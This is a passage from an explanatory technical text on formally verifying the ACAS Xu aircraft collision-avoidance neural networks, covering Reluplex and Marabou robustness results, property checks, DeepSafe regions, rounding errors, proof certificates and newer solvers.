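Every solution of B is then also a solution of A, so a combination of cases with no solution in A has none in B either. For robustness queries around the same input, the solver can therefore reuse clauses learned at a larger δ for a smaller one, but not the reverse. In the toy network, for example, the active case contains no counterexample at δ = 0.025, so the solver could store the clause "the ReLU is not active". At δ = 0.0375, x = 0.5175 is a counterexample with the ReLU active. If the solver reused the stored clause, it would miss this counterexample and wrongly return UNSAT.

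This restriction limits which clauses a binary search can reuse. Each new δ is larger than every δ proved safe so far and smaller than every δ with a known counterexample. The search therefore cannot reuse clauses from the UNSAT queries, which had to refute every branch. Apart from queries that timed out, that leaves only the SAT queries, which may have found their counterexample early and produced few clauses.

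For an ACAS Xu network, each δ needs four queries, one for each rival advisory, which further limits the reuse of clauses. Clauses from one rival's query are not generally valid for another's, because an output where strong left beats the original advisory need not be one where weak right does.

Reuse still saved time in practice. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest safe δ around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, to a precision of 0.001. Marabou finished 185 of these searches with reuse and 160 without, and reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

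Cutting the input box in half suits the method better, because each half lies inside the original box and can inherit all of its clauses. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on queries from a spacecraft-docking controller, whose four-dimensional state is closer to ACAS Xu's input than an image is. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. These averages cover the 491 queries that needed at least one cut and exclude 189 easier ones, which had nothing to reuse.

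## What was proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the 45 networks. They picked five arbitrary inputs and ran Reluplex on each with five values of δ. UNSAT means the advisory is the same throughout the box. The times are in seconds.

| Input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 609 | SAT, 24 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 135 |
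| Point 2 | UNSAT, 5 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 5,880 |
| Point 3 | UNSAT, 1 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 863 |
| Point 4 | UNSAT, 7 | UNSAT, 656 | SAT, 1,168 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 2 |
| Point 5 | UNSAT, 6 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 14,560 |

The network is robust at points 2, 3 and 5 for every δ tested. At points 1 and 4 it is robust for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05. δ is probably in rescaled units, in which case 0.025 allows errors of about 1,500 feet in the distance and 9 degrees in each angle, and 0.05 allows twice as much.

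Because the boxes around a point are nested, seven of the 25 answers imply all the others: UNSAT at 0.1 for points 2, 3 and 5, and UNSAT at 0.025 and SAT at 0.05 for points 1 and 4. The other runs are useful mainly for their times. At point 5, the largest box took about 2,400 times as long as the smallest, but it has 100,000 times the volume, because it is ten times as wide in each of five dimensions. Covering it with boxes of the smaller size, at 6 seconds each, would take about a week. One large proof is therefore much faster than many small ones, as long as the solver can finish it.

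The times for SAT answers follow no such pattern. At point 4, Reluplex found a counterexample in 2 seconds at δ = 0.1 but needed almost 20 minutes at 0.05. At point 1, it was quickest on the smallest of the three unsafe boxes. A larger box contains at least as many counterexamples but also more space to search, so the time depends on where the solver searches first.

### How much five points can show

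Each UNSAT answer covers every input in its box, but covering the whole input space of one network would take about 3,125 boxes with δ = 0.1, as calculated earlier. The three proofs at that size therefore cover about 0.1% of the space, and the proofs for points 1 and 4 add almost nothing. The test did not include the other 44 networks.

We also can't use the five points to estimate what share of the network's inputs is robust. Katz and colleagues call the points arbitrary and do not claim to have drawn them from a distribution of real encounters. Even if the points were a random sample, three robust points out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the share of inputs that are robust at δ = 0.1.

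The two failures are also hard to interpret because the paper gives neither the coordinates of the points nor the advisories at the counterexamples. Points 1 and 4 may lie close to a border where the advisory should change, or the network may have a small region near them where it gives the wrong advisory.

The test shows that exact proofs were feasible for a network with 300 ReLUs, even in boxes that allow large errors. The three proofs at δ = 0.1 took about two hours on average. At that rate, one computer in 2017 would have needed roughly 257 days to cover each network's 3,125 boxes, or 32 years for all 45 networks. The boxes are independent, so many computers could share the work.

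### How much the scores change

In their follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues tested the second definition of local robustness, which requires every score to change by less than ε. They again used one ACAS Xu network and five arbitrary points, with δ fixed at 0.018. The table shows whether the property holds, then the time in seconds on one machine and on five.

| Input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
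|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | no, 5 / 5 | no, 7,548 / 785 | yes, 38,161 / 9,145 |
| Point 2 | yes, 1,272 / 277 | yes, 989 / 248 | yes, 747 / 191 |
| Point 3 | yes, 460 / 103 | yes, 480 / 134 | yes, 400 / 93 |
| Point 4 | no, 17 / 17 | yes, 774 / 249 | yes, 512 / 132 |
| Point 5 | yes, 1,479 / 333 | yes, 1,115 / 259 | yes, 934 / 230 |

At points 2, 3 and 5, no score changes by 0.01 or more within the box. The largest change is between 0.01 and 0.02 at point 4, and between 0.02 and 0.03 at point 1. These are the same two numbers as in the first test, so the five points are probably the same, although the paper doesn't confirm it. If they are, then because 0.018 is less than 0.025, the first test already proves that the advisory stays the same in all five boxes, including the one at point 1, where the scores change most.

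The proof for point 1 at ε = 0.03 took 38,161 seconds (more than ten hours) on one machine and 9,145 seconds on five. This is at least 40 times as long as any of the other four points took at the same ε. A likely reason is that the true largest change at point 1 is close to 0.03, so rough bounds cannot rule out a violation and the solver has to split more ReLUs. The times for points 2 and 5 fit this explanation, since they fall steadily as ε grows and the margin widens.

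At ε = 0.02, five machines refuted the property for point 1 almost ten times as fast as one. The speedup was more than fivefold probably because the five machines did less work in total. The property splits into ten queries, and a single SAT answer refutes it. One machine may spend hours on queries that turn out to be UNSAT before it reaches the one with a counterexample, whereas five machines can reach that query early and stop.

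### The limit for global robustness

Global robustness would make the choice of points unnecessary, but Katz and colleagues could not prove it for any of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. To handle larger networks, they proposed dividing the input region into parts and checking each on a separate machine, but they left this for later work and the paper has no results for it. The parts would have to overlap by at least δ so that some machine checks each pair of close inputs on opposite sides of a dividing line. Katz and colleagues would start with the parts where the scores change most steeply, because one violation ends the whole check.

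### Ten properties that name the right advisory

A local robustness proof doesn't show whether the advisory is right. The Reluplex paper's tests of ten other properties, φ1 to φ10, therefore reveal more about the quality of the networks. Most of these properties specify which advisory the network should or shouldn't give in some region. Katz and colleagues wanted to show that the networks don't give unnecessary turning advisories, that regions with one advisory contain no stray patches of another, and that strong turns don't appear when τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, is large.

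| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | intruder distant and much slower than ownship | score of clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 109.6 |
| φ2 | same as φ1 | clear of conflict doesn't have the worst score | 36 | holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23.0 |
| φ3 | intruder close, directly ahead and approaching head-on | not clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all | 7.8 |
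| φ4 | intruder close, directly ahead, flying the same way but slower | not clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all | 3.5 |
| φ5 | intruder very close, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
| φ6 | intruder at least 12,000 ft away | clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 50.1 |
| φ7 | τ = 100 s, previous advisory clear of conflict | no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| φ8 | τ = 100 s, previous advisory weak left, intruder behind | clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | fails | 11.1 |
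| φ9 | previous advisory weak right, intruder ahead on the right | strong left | 1 | holds | 27.7 |
| φ10 | intruder at least 36,000 ft away | clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

These are 171 checks, counting each network separately. Reluplex proved 130 of them, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. The 166 checks that finished took 244 hours in total.

The proofs of φ3 and φ4 are the most useful for safety, because they concern dangerous encounters and cover 42 of the 45 networks. When an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, none of these networks advises clear of conflict at the speeds the properties cover. The three networks left out are those with clear of conflict as the previous advisory and a τ of 60 seconds or more. Katz and colleagues give no reason for leaving them out, but clear of conflict may well be the right advisory when the aircraft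 have at least a minute until they lose vertical separation. The two properties exclude only clear of conflict, so they would allow a turn in the wrong direction.

The short descriptions of the properties are often broader than the queries. φ6 is described as requiring the network to advise clear of conflict if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formal version also requires the intruder to be at least 40 degrees off ownship's nose and its heading relative to ownship to be between −180 and −179.7 degrees, which is less than a thousandth of all possible headings. For φ10, the range of headings is about 0.6 degrees wide. φ3 covers headings from 177.6 to 180 degrees but omits −180 to −177.6, the other half of the same head-on encounter.

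The narrow ranges make the queries easier, but even so the proof of φ6 took 50 hours and 548,496 case splits.

### A weak property and a wrong one

φ1 and φ2 share the input limits that earlier helped to identify the units of δ. "Distant" is relative here: at 1,145 feet per second, the lowest speed these properties allow it, ownship covers the minimum distance of 55,948 feet in 49 seconds.

φ1 is the most expensive of the ten, with about 110 hours for the 41 proofs, and also one of the weakest. It puts an upper limit of 1,500 on the score of clear of conflict but doesn't mention the other four scores. The advisory depends only on which score is lowest, so φ1 doesn't show that the network advises clear of conflict, or even that it ranks it above any other advisory.

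φ2 does compare the scores. It requires that clear of conflict is never the worst of the five, and Katz and colleagues checked it on the 36 networks whose previous advisory is a turn. It failed on 35 of them. At least 31 of these networks satisfy φ1, since only four of the φ1 checks timed out. They give clear of conflict a score below the limit, but there are inputs where every other advisory scores better still.

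Katz and colleagues came to regard the failures of φ2 as acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turning advisory they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. This explains why the previous advisory can score better than clear of conflict, but not why the other three do too. Once clear of conflict isn't the best advisory, its rank makes no difference to the flight, because the aircraft follows only the best one. These 35 networks can still advise a turn for a distant, slow intruder. The solver can't determine whether that is sensible persistence or an unnecessary alert, which is a question about the design of the system. The property didn't take the previous advisory into account, and only the counterexamples showed that this mattered.

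### The failure that matched a known error

The counterexample to φ8 was a real error in the network for τ = 100 seconds and a previous advisory of weak left. Under φ8, when the intruder is behind ownship on the right and flies in nearly the same direction, the network should either continue with weak left or change to clear of conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex returned an input for which the network does neither and disagrees with the lookup table.

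The solver confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network. The result is still good evidence that the search finds real errors, and it gives the developers an exact input to use in training.

φ7 is the most direct statement of the third aim, that strong turns don't appear at large τ. It applies to every distance up to 60,760 feet, every pair of angles and the full range of both speeds, which is practically the whole input space of the network. Katz and colleagues blame this large region and the particular network for the timeout. With φ7 undecided and φ8 refuted, they had no proof for either of the properties about large τ.

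### DeepSafe: regions instead of points

People chose the five points and the ten properties. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) instead uses known inputs to select regions to check. It looks for regions in which all the known inputs have the same correct advisory, then uses Reluplex to check whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in the region.

They applied it to one ACAS Xu network, with 2,662,704 inputs whose correct advisories were known. This is almost exactly a 45th of the 120 million points in the reduced table, so the advisories presumably come from the table. (The paper describes the network as having 8 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs each, which is probably a slip, because the networks have 300 ReLUs in total.)

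To find the regions, Gopinath and colleagues adapted k-means, a standard algorithm for dividing points into k clusters. It starts with k random centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. K-means ignores the advisories, so a cluster can contain inputs with different ones. DeepSafe first runs it with k equal to the number of advisories, then divides each mixed cluster again, with k equal to the number of advisories in that cluster, until every cluster contains only one advisory. This produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input, averaging about 375 inputs each, and 146 with a single input.

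The edge of a cluster may lie close to a border between two advisories, so DeepSafe checks only the inputs within a distance r of the cluster's centre, where r is the average distance of the known inputs from the centre. It sends Reluplex one query per rival advisory, starting with the rival that scores best at the centre, which is the most likely to produce a counterexample. An UNSAT answer for one rival still holds if the solver times out on the others. Gopinath and colleagues call this guarantee against a single rival targeted robustness.

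They ran the method on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each.

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| UNSAT for all four rivals | 18 |
| UNSAT for some rivals, timeout for the rest | 9 |
| timeout for all rivals | 3 |
| counterexample found | 6 |
| no result in the paper | 4 |

Domain experts confirmed that the 18 regions were safe. A similar test went much worse on a network for handwritten digits, which has 784 inputs instead of five. Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten clusters that Gopinath and colleagues checked, and in eight of them it found one for every wrong digit.

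### What the experts made of the counterexamples

A counterexample in a DeepSafe region is more likely to be an error than one near an arbitrary point, because all the known inputs around it have the same advisory. But it could still be an unrealistic input or lie across a correct boundary between advisories that isn't apparent from the known inputs. The developers of the networks suggested that a valid counterexample should also have the same intruder heading and two speeds as nearby inputs that the network handles correctly.

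Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search in two slices of each of the six clusters. Both slices let only the distance and angle to the intruder vary. The first fixed the remaining three inputs at their values at the cluster's centre, and the second fixed them at the combination that occurs most often in the cluster. The search found no counterexamples in either slice for two of the clusters. It found counterexamples in the other four, and the experts agreed that these counterexamples were valid.

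The examples look serious. In two of them the network advises strong left where strong right is correct, in a third it does the opposite, and in the fourth it advises strong right where the correct advisory is clear of conflict. The experts still considered the network fairly robust. They described the errors as border cases or as limited to a small range, and not interesting or crucial enough to worry about. This may be reasonable, since left and right may be about equally good when, for instance, an intruder approaches almost exactly head-on. But the paper reports only the experts' opinion and includes no simulation of what would happen to an aircraft that followed the wrong advisory.

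### How large the safe regions are

The 18 safe regions are smaller than they appear. DeepSafe clusters the ACAS Xu inputs by straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't handle. For the query, it replaces this with the sum of the five absolute differences but keeps the same r. The sum is never smaller than the straight-line distance, so every input that the solver checks does lie in the region, and every counterexample counts. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion is correct.)

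The reverse doesn't hold, and many inputs in the region are never checked. In five dimensions, the inputs whose differences add up to at most r fill a volume of (2⁵/5!)·r⁵, or about 0.27r⁵. The inputs within a straight-line distance of r fill (8π²/15)·r⁵, or about 5.26r⁵. An UNSAT answer therefore covers only about 5% of the region's volume. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof holds only for the part of the cluster that the solver checked, though they don't say how small that part is. A solver that supports straight-line distance could check the whole region. A box that encloses the region would also cover all of it, but could produce counterexamples outside it.

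The 40 clusters are also only 0.6% of all 7,246, and Gopinath and colleagues chose the densest ones because they expected the network to be most consistent there. We therefore can't infer from the 18 successes how many of the other clusters are safe. In a sparse cluster, the known inputs lie further apart, which leaves more room for a border that the data doesn't show. Gopinath and colleagues also point out that some inputs between the known ones may need a different advisory, even where the network and all the known inputs in a cluster agree. The solver would still report such a region as safe.

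## Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Reluplex's search is only guaranteed to give correct answers in exact arithmetic, but the program rounds its numbers. Running the network on the counterexample still shows whether a SAT answer is correct. An UNSAT answer depends on the search ruling out every branch, so a rounding error that wrongly closes a branch can hide a counterexample.

This can happen even in the toy network. For x₀ = 0.48 and δ = 0.03, the range ends at the tie at x = 0.51, so the correct answer is SAT. Double precision, the usual number format with about 16 significant digits, turns 20 × 0.51 into a number slightly below 10.2. The computed upper bound on h is then 0.1999999999999993 instead of 0.2, and clear of conflict seems to score at most 1.9999999999999964. A solver that relied on these bounds would return UNSAT.

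### How Reluplex limits the error

Katz and colleagues chose double precision because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every pivot multiplies and divides fractions, and their numerators and denominators can become very long. To keep the rounding error small, the program tries to avoid pivots that divide by tiny numbers. It also measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots:

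error = Σᵢ |α(xᵢ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·α(xⱼ)|.

Here α(x) is the current value of x, the cᵢⱼ are the coefficients of the original tableau, and i runs over the variables that were basic at the start. The formula recalculates each of these variables from the original equations and adds up the differences from their current values. With exact arithmetic, the result would be 0.

If the total error across the original equations exceeds 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilds the tableau. A robustness query has 306 of these equations, so an average error of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per equation triggers a rebuild. The program starts again from the original tableau and pivots directly to the current set of basic variables. This takes at most 306 pivots, however many the search has made, so less error builds up. Most of the ACAS Xu tests needed two rebuilds or fewer.

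Katz and colleagues say that these safeguards do not guarantee soundness. The formula measures errors in the current values, but an UNSAT answer depends on the coefficients and the bounds. As they describe it, the rebuilding replaces only the coefficients, so a wrong bound that the solver derived from an inaccurate equation would remain. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites reports that Reluplex and another verifier, MIPVerify, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks.

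### A tree of contradictions

One remedy would be to prove the solver's code correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes this as close to infeasible for a program as large as Marabou. Alternatively, the solver can record evidence for each UNSAT answer, so that a much simpler program can check it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that had it.

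The evidence is a tree that mirrors the search. Each inner node is a case split, and each leaf is a branch in which the linear constraints contradict each other. Every leaf carries a certificate based on Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear constraints. In the version for Marabou, the equations have the form A·V = 0, where V is the list of variables, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. Exactly one of two things is then true:

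- some V within the bounds satisfies all the equations, or
- there is a list of weights w, one per equation, such that w·A·V is negative for every V within the bounds.

In the second case there is no solution, because w·A·V has to equal 0. The list w is the certificate.

Marabou gets these weights with little extra computation. Each equation in the tableau is a weighted sum of the original ones, so Marabou only has to keep track of the weights. When it tightens a bound, it updates a list of weights that can be used to derive the new bound directly from the limits in the query and the assumptions of the splits. It stores one list for each lower bound and one for each upper bound, and overwrites each list when its bound changes. It therefore doesn't need a separate record of every tightening step, even in a search with many thousands of them.

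### A certificate for the small network

The absolute-value network, with x between −0.4 and 0.4 and y ≥ 0.5, gave an UNSAT query that took one split. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, z₁ ≥ 0 and the equations are:

| Equation | Source |
|---|---|
| E₁: z₁ − x = 0 | first hidden sum |
| E₂: z₂ + x = 0 | second hidden sum |
| E₃: y − h₁ − h₂ = 0 | output |
| E₄: h₁ − z₁ = 0 | the split |

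The proof first needs an upper bound on h₂. Adding E₁ and E₂ gives z₁ + z₂ = 0, so z₂ is at most 0. The second ReLU therefore outputs 0, and h₂ ≤ 0. This last step depends on the ReLU, so no weighted sum of the equations can prove it. Marabou stores it as a lemma containing the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) that prove z₂ ≤ 0 and the name of the ReLU rule that turns this into h₂ ≤ 0.

The certificate for the leaf is w = (−1, 0, −1, −1). The weighted sum is

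−(z₁ − x) − (y − h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − z₁) = x − y + h₂.

This has to be 0, but its largest possible value is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1. The branch has no solution.

In the other branch, h₁ = 0. Since z₂ = −x is at most 0.4, a lemma gives h₂ ≤ 0.4. The certificate (0, 0, −1) for the three original equations yields h₁ + h₂ − y, which is at most 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Both leaves have a certificate, so the tree proves the whole query UNSAT.

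A program can check such a tree without searching, pivoting or dividing. It compares the root with the query, confirms that every split covers both cases of a ReLU, checks that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and recalculates the sum at every leaf.

The certificates also tolerate some rounding in the weights. Suppose the solver had recorded −1.0000001 instead of −1 for E₄. Then h₁ and z₁ would no longer cancel exactly, but the remainder could raise the sum by at most 0.00000004. That is far too little to make the sum positive, so the new weights are also a valid certificate. Rounding can invalidate a certificate only when the contradiction holds by a very small margin.

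### Proofs for the ACAS Xu networks

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on all 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, presumably φ1 to φ4. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs for these 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected the certificates of 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. The rejected leaves came from 16 queries, and the proofs for the other 97 passed completely.

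A branch may have no solution even if the recorded weights fail to show it, so an answer can be right when its certificate is rejected. Isac and colleagues sent the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with exact arithmetic. It confirmed each as UNSAT in less than 20 seconds. A leaf is much easier for such a solver than a full query, because Marabou has already made the case splits.

Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking them took less time than solving the queries. The reported saving, "a factor of 66.5%", could mean checking took a third or two thirds as long.

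The 5.7% figure leaves out part of the overhead of proof production. Isac and colleagues had to switch off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods because the proof module could not record their steps. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production still worked with only some of the solver's features. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts to record, so an error at that stage could lead to a correct proof of the wrong query.

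These tests did not include δ-local robustness. The method applies to it unchanged because robustness queries have the same form, but the program that produced the 2017 robustness proofs recorded no certificates.

### Smaller proofs

Memory became the main obstacle. In the tests of *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, an ACAS Xu proof contained 302,021 lists of weights on average. Marabou's newer encoding adds an equation for every ReLU, giving these networks about 605 in total. Stored in full, with one eight-byte weight per equation in each list, such a proof would take up about 1.5 GB. The average number of lists covers only queries that Marabou finished.

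Many of the lists belong to lemmas that no leaf uses. The improved version of Marabou finds these lemmas by dependency analysis. When a branch fails, it traces the bounds in the leaf's sum back to the lemmas behind them, much as solvers derive conflict clauses. It can delete the unused lemmas once it has finished with the part of the tree where they apply.

A second step, minimisation, removes lemmas that a leaf uses but could do without. In the active branch above, the lemma h₂ ≤ 0 lowers the largest value of the sum from 0.3 to −0.1, so the proof needs it. If it had lowered the sum by less than 0.1, the sum would have stayed negative without it. The program goes through the lemmas from the smallest contribution to the largest and removes them for as long as the contradiction survives. (The printed algorithm also removes a lemma if the sum would rise to exactly 0, which is no longer a contradiction.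 A checker would reject the resulting certificate.)

The table shows the results for the same kind of test, which checked four properties on each of 45 networks and limited each query to five hours and 16 GB.

| | Original proofs | Dependency analysis | Analysis and minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proof size (lists of weights) | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Average checking time | 66.4 s | 8.7 s | 7.8 s |
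| Average solving time | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |
| UNSAT answers | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| SAT answers | 41 | 44 | 44 |
| Out of time | 0 | 29 | 21 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 |

Across the queries that every version solved, minimisation on average made the proofs 82.5% smaller, cut checking time by 88% and increased solving time by 10.7%. The number of solved queries may matter more to an engineer, and dependency analysis alone did slightly better on that measure, with 25 more UNSAT answers than the original version. One query either failed the proof check or ran out of memory. The 2022 tests also included a single query with many rejected leaves, and the newer paper suggests that Marabou is numerically unstable on that query.

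*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shrinking the network before proving anything about it. The method removes ReLUs with similar bounds and replaces their effect on the next layer with a range. If a removed ReLU outputs between 0.1 and 0.3 and the next sum multiplies it by 2, that sum gets an extra term between 0.2 and 0.6. As with a linear relaxation, an UNSAT answer for the smaller network also holds for the original.

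One part of the full proof shows that the smaller network satisfies the property, and the other shows that it covers the original. If the smaller network has a counterexample that the original doesn't share, the method restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later. The ACAS Xu networks have only 50 ReLUs per layer, so there may be less to merge than in a large image network.

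### Checking the checker

The first checker for Marabou's proofs was a C++ program that also rounded its numbers. Desmartin and colleagues replaced it with Imarabou, written in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic. Its core relies on a version of Farkas' lemma and on the result that a valid certificate means the linear constraints have no solution, and Imandra has verified proofs of both. As far as its developers know, Imarabou is the first checker for neural network proofs with a formally verified core.

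The rest of the program is not yet fully verified. For example, the program must also check that the splits in the tree cover every case, and Desmartin and colleagues have proved only some of the guarantees needed for this. Imarabou was designed for reliability over speed, though they expect better data structures to make it faster.

Writing proofs in a format that several programs can read also reduces the reliance on one checker. In PICID, Isac and colleagues export Marabou's proofs in Alethe, a general format for proofs from SMT solvers. Marabou first tests each certificate itself. If one fails, Marabou marks the leaf as open so that an external solver with more reliable arithmetic can handle it. The work done manually for the 77 leaves thus becomes a regular step.

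*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that solvers export their certificates as exact fractions. For constraints of the form A·v ≤ b, a certificate is a list of weights y with y ≥ 0, y·A = 0 and y·b < 0. Adding up the constraints with these weights gives 0 ≤ y·b, which contradicts y·b < 0. The variables must cancel exactly, so rounded weights would usually fail, unlike in Marabou's version. However, the certificates can be short, because with d variables there is always one with at most d + 1 non-zero weights. An ACAS Xu robustness query has 610 variables, so each leaf needs at most 611 non-zero weights, however many inequalities the solver has added.

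### The arithmetic on board

Even a perfectly checked proof is about a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the aircraft's computer rounds. The toy network can give different advisories for the same input, depending on the hardware. The double-precision number closest to 0.51 is slightly larger than 0.51, so the network selects weak left for that input in exact arithmetic. A program that rounds after every operation gets 1.9999999999999964 for clear of conflict and selects that instead. On a processor that multiplies and adds in one step with a single rounding, the score is just above 2 and the network selects weak left again.

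Jia and Rinard showed that such differences can invalidate a verifier's guarantee in practice. They took image-recognition networks that MIPVerify had declared robust around certain images and ran them with five common implementations of the same calculations. Each implementation misclassified some images that, according to the verifier, it could not misclassify. This happened in 82 of 320 cases. The network had only just passed the verifier's test on these images, so the result is weak evidence about typical inputs. But a binary search for the largest safe δ ends at this kind of borderline case.

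Adding a margin to the query can guard against rounding errors. Suppose that rounding on the aircraft's computer changes each score by at most e. The query can then test whether a rival j can reach s_j ≤ s_a + 2e instead of s_j ≤ s_a. This is hardly more difficult to write. If the answer is UNSAT for every rival, the original advisory a always leads by more than 2e, so the computer still selects it. A lead of 2ε protects the advisory under (δ, ε)-local robustness for the same reason.

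Jia and Rinard warn that a margin guarantees nothing if the verifier does not account for its own rounding errors. Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic would solve that problem, but someone would still have to prove a value for e. That value depends on the order of the additions, the number format and the processor, so changing any of them may require a new one. Proving a value should be easier for the small ACAS Xu networks than for the image networks that Jia and Rinard had in mind.

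They also suggest restricting the weights and values inside the network to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible rounding error, the computer can remove the error by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value. The solver and the aircraft would then use identical numbers. The existing ACAS Xu networks don't have this form, so their developers would have to convert or retrain them and prove the properties again.

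## Later solvers on the same networks

Queries that took Reluplex hours or days now take seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs each answered all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. None of the three is derived from Reluplex. They calculate bounds with less computation, run many calculations at once on graphics processors (GPUs), and can split the input box instead of the ReLUs.

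### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou, which succeeded Reluplex in 2019, began as a from-scratch rewrite of the same method. It kept the simplex steps, ReLU repairs and case splits, but had its own linear-programming engine and also accepted max functions. Its developers tested φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, for a total of 180 queries. The 2017 tests of the same four properties had only 165 queries because they left out some networks, so totals from the two sets are not comparable.

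Marabou can also divide a query into independent parts, assign them to idle processors, and divide parts again as the search goes on. According to *Marabou 2.0*, it splits the input ranges by default if the network has at most ten inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and splits ReLUs otherwise. The 2024 version could not yet produce proofs in this parallel mode.

The 2024 version kept the simplex engine but replaced the Reluplex repairs with DeepSoI, a procedure that minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, which may break others, and it does not measure whether the assignment as a whole is improving.

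For a ReLU with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, neither h nor h − z can be negative, and the ReLU is correct exactly when one of them is 0. The smaller of the two therefore measures the violation. "The smaller of the two" is not linear, so the solver picks one of them for each ReLU and lets the simplex method minimise the sum. Take the absolute-value network again, with x between −1 and 1 and y ≥ 0.5:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Sum to minimise | Smallest value |
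|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | h₂ | y | 0.5 |
| h₁ − x | h₂ + x | y | 0.5 |
| h₁ − x | h₂ | y − x | 0 |
| h₁ | h₂ + x | y + x | 0 |

With the third choice, the sum reaches 0 at x = y = 0.5, which is a solution of the query. If the solver starts with the first choice, it can't get the sum below 0.5, so it changes its choice for one of the ReLUs, partly at random. If this doesn't lead to a solution, it splits the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the sum.

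Marabou 2.0 also made splits faster. Before the search starts, it introduces a variable a = h − z with a ≥ 0 for every ReLU with input z and output h, so the active case needs only the new bound a ≤ 0, not a new equation. In its developers' measurements, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. Marabou 2.0 also recalculates the bounds layer by layer in every new branch, by default with the kind of linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses.

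These improvements are hard to convert into solving times for the ACAS Xu queries. The best version in the proof-production tests answered 151 of the 180 queries within five hours each, but it ran without some of Marabou's faster methods, so ordinary Marabou may do considerably better.

### Symbolic intervals and input splitting

ReluVal, a program from 2018, calculates intervals for the values in the network without a linear-programming solver. It writes the ends of each interval as formulas in the inputs. Suppose a network computes v = 3x and w = 2x, with x between 0 and 0.4, and then subtracts w from v. Ordinary intervals put v between 0 and 1.2 and w between 0 and 0.8, which gives a range of −0.8 to 1.2 for v − w. The formulas give v − w = x, which lies between 0 and 0.4.

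If the bounds don't fix a ReLU, no single linear formula describes its output, so ReluVal has to replace part of the formula with a constant, which loosens all later bounds. If the bounds become too loose to prove the property, ReluVal cuts the range of an input in half and starts again on each half. In the absolute-value network with x between −0.4 and 0.4, a cut at x = 0 fixes both ReLUs in each half. The formula is then y = x for positive x and y = −x for negative x, so y is at most 0.4.

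One cut can fix several ReLUs, but it helps less when the network has more inputs. If each of d inputs can vary by ±δ, the range of a sum in the first hidden layer has width 2δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). When all the weights are equally large, halving the range of one input narrows this range by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for the 784 inputs of a small image.

Halving the range of every input of an ACAS Xu box once produces 32 boxes, each with half the original δ. That is manageable, and most of the boxes may need no further cuts. Doing the same for every pixel of the image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

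A program that relies on input splitting alone may never finish, because an input range can be halved forever, whereas there are only 300 ReLUs to split. Near a border between advisories, the lead of the best score shrinks towards 0, and the boxes may never become small enough for the bounds to prove anything. Such a program is therefore not complete in the way that Reluplex is, although these exact ties rarely matter in practice.

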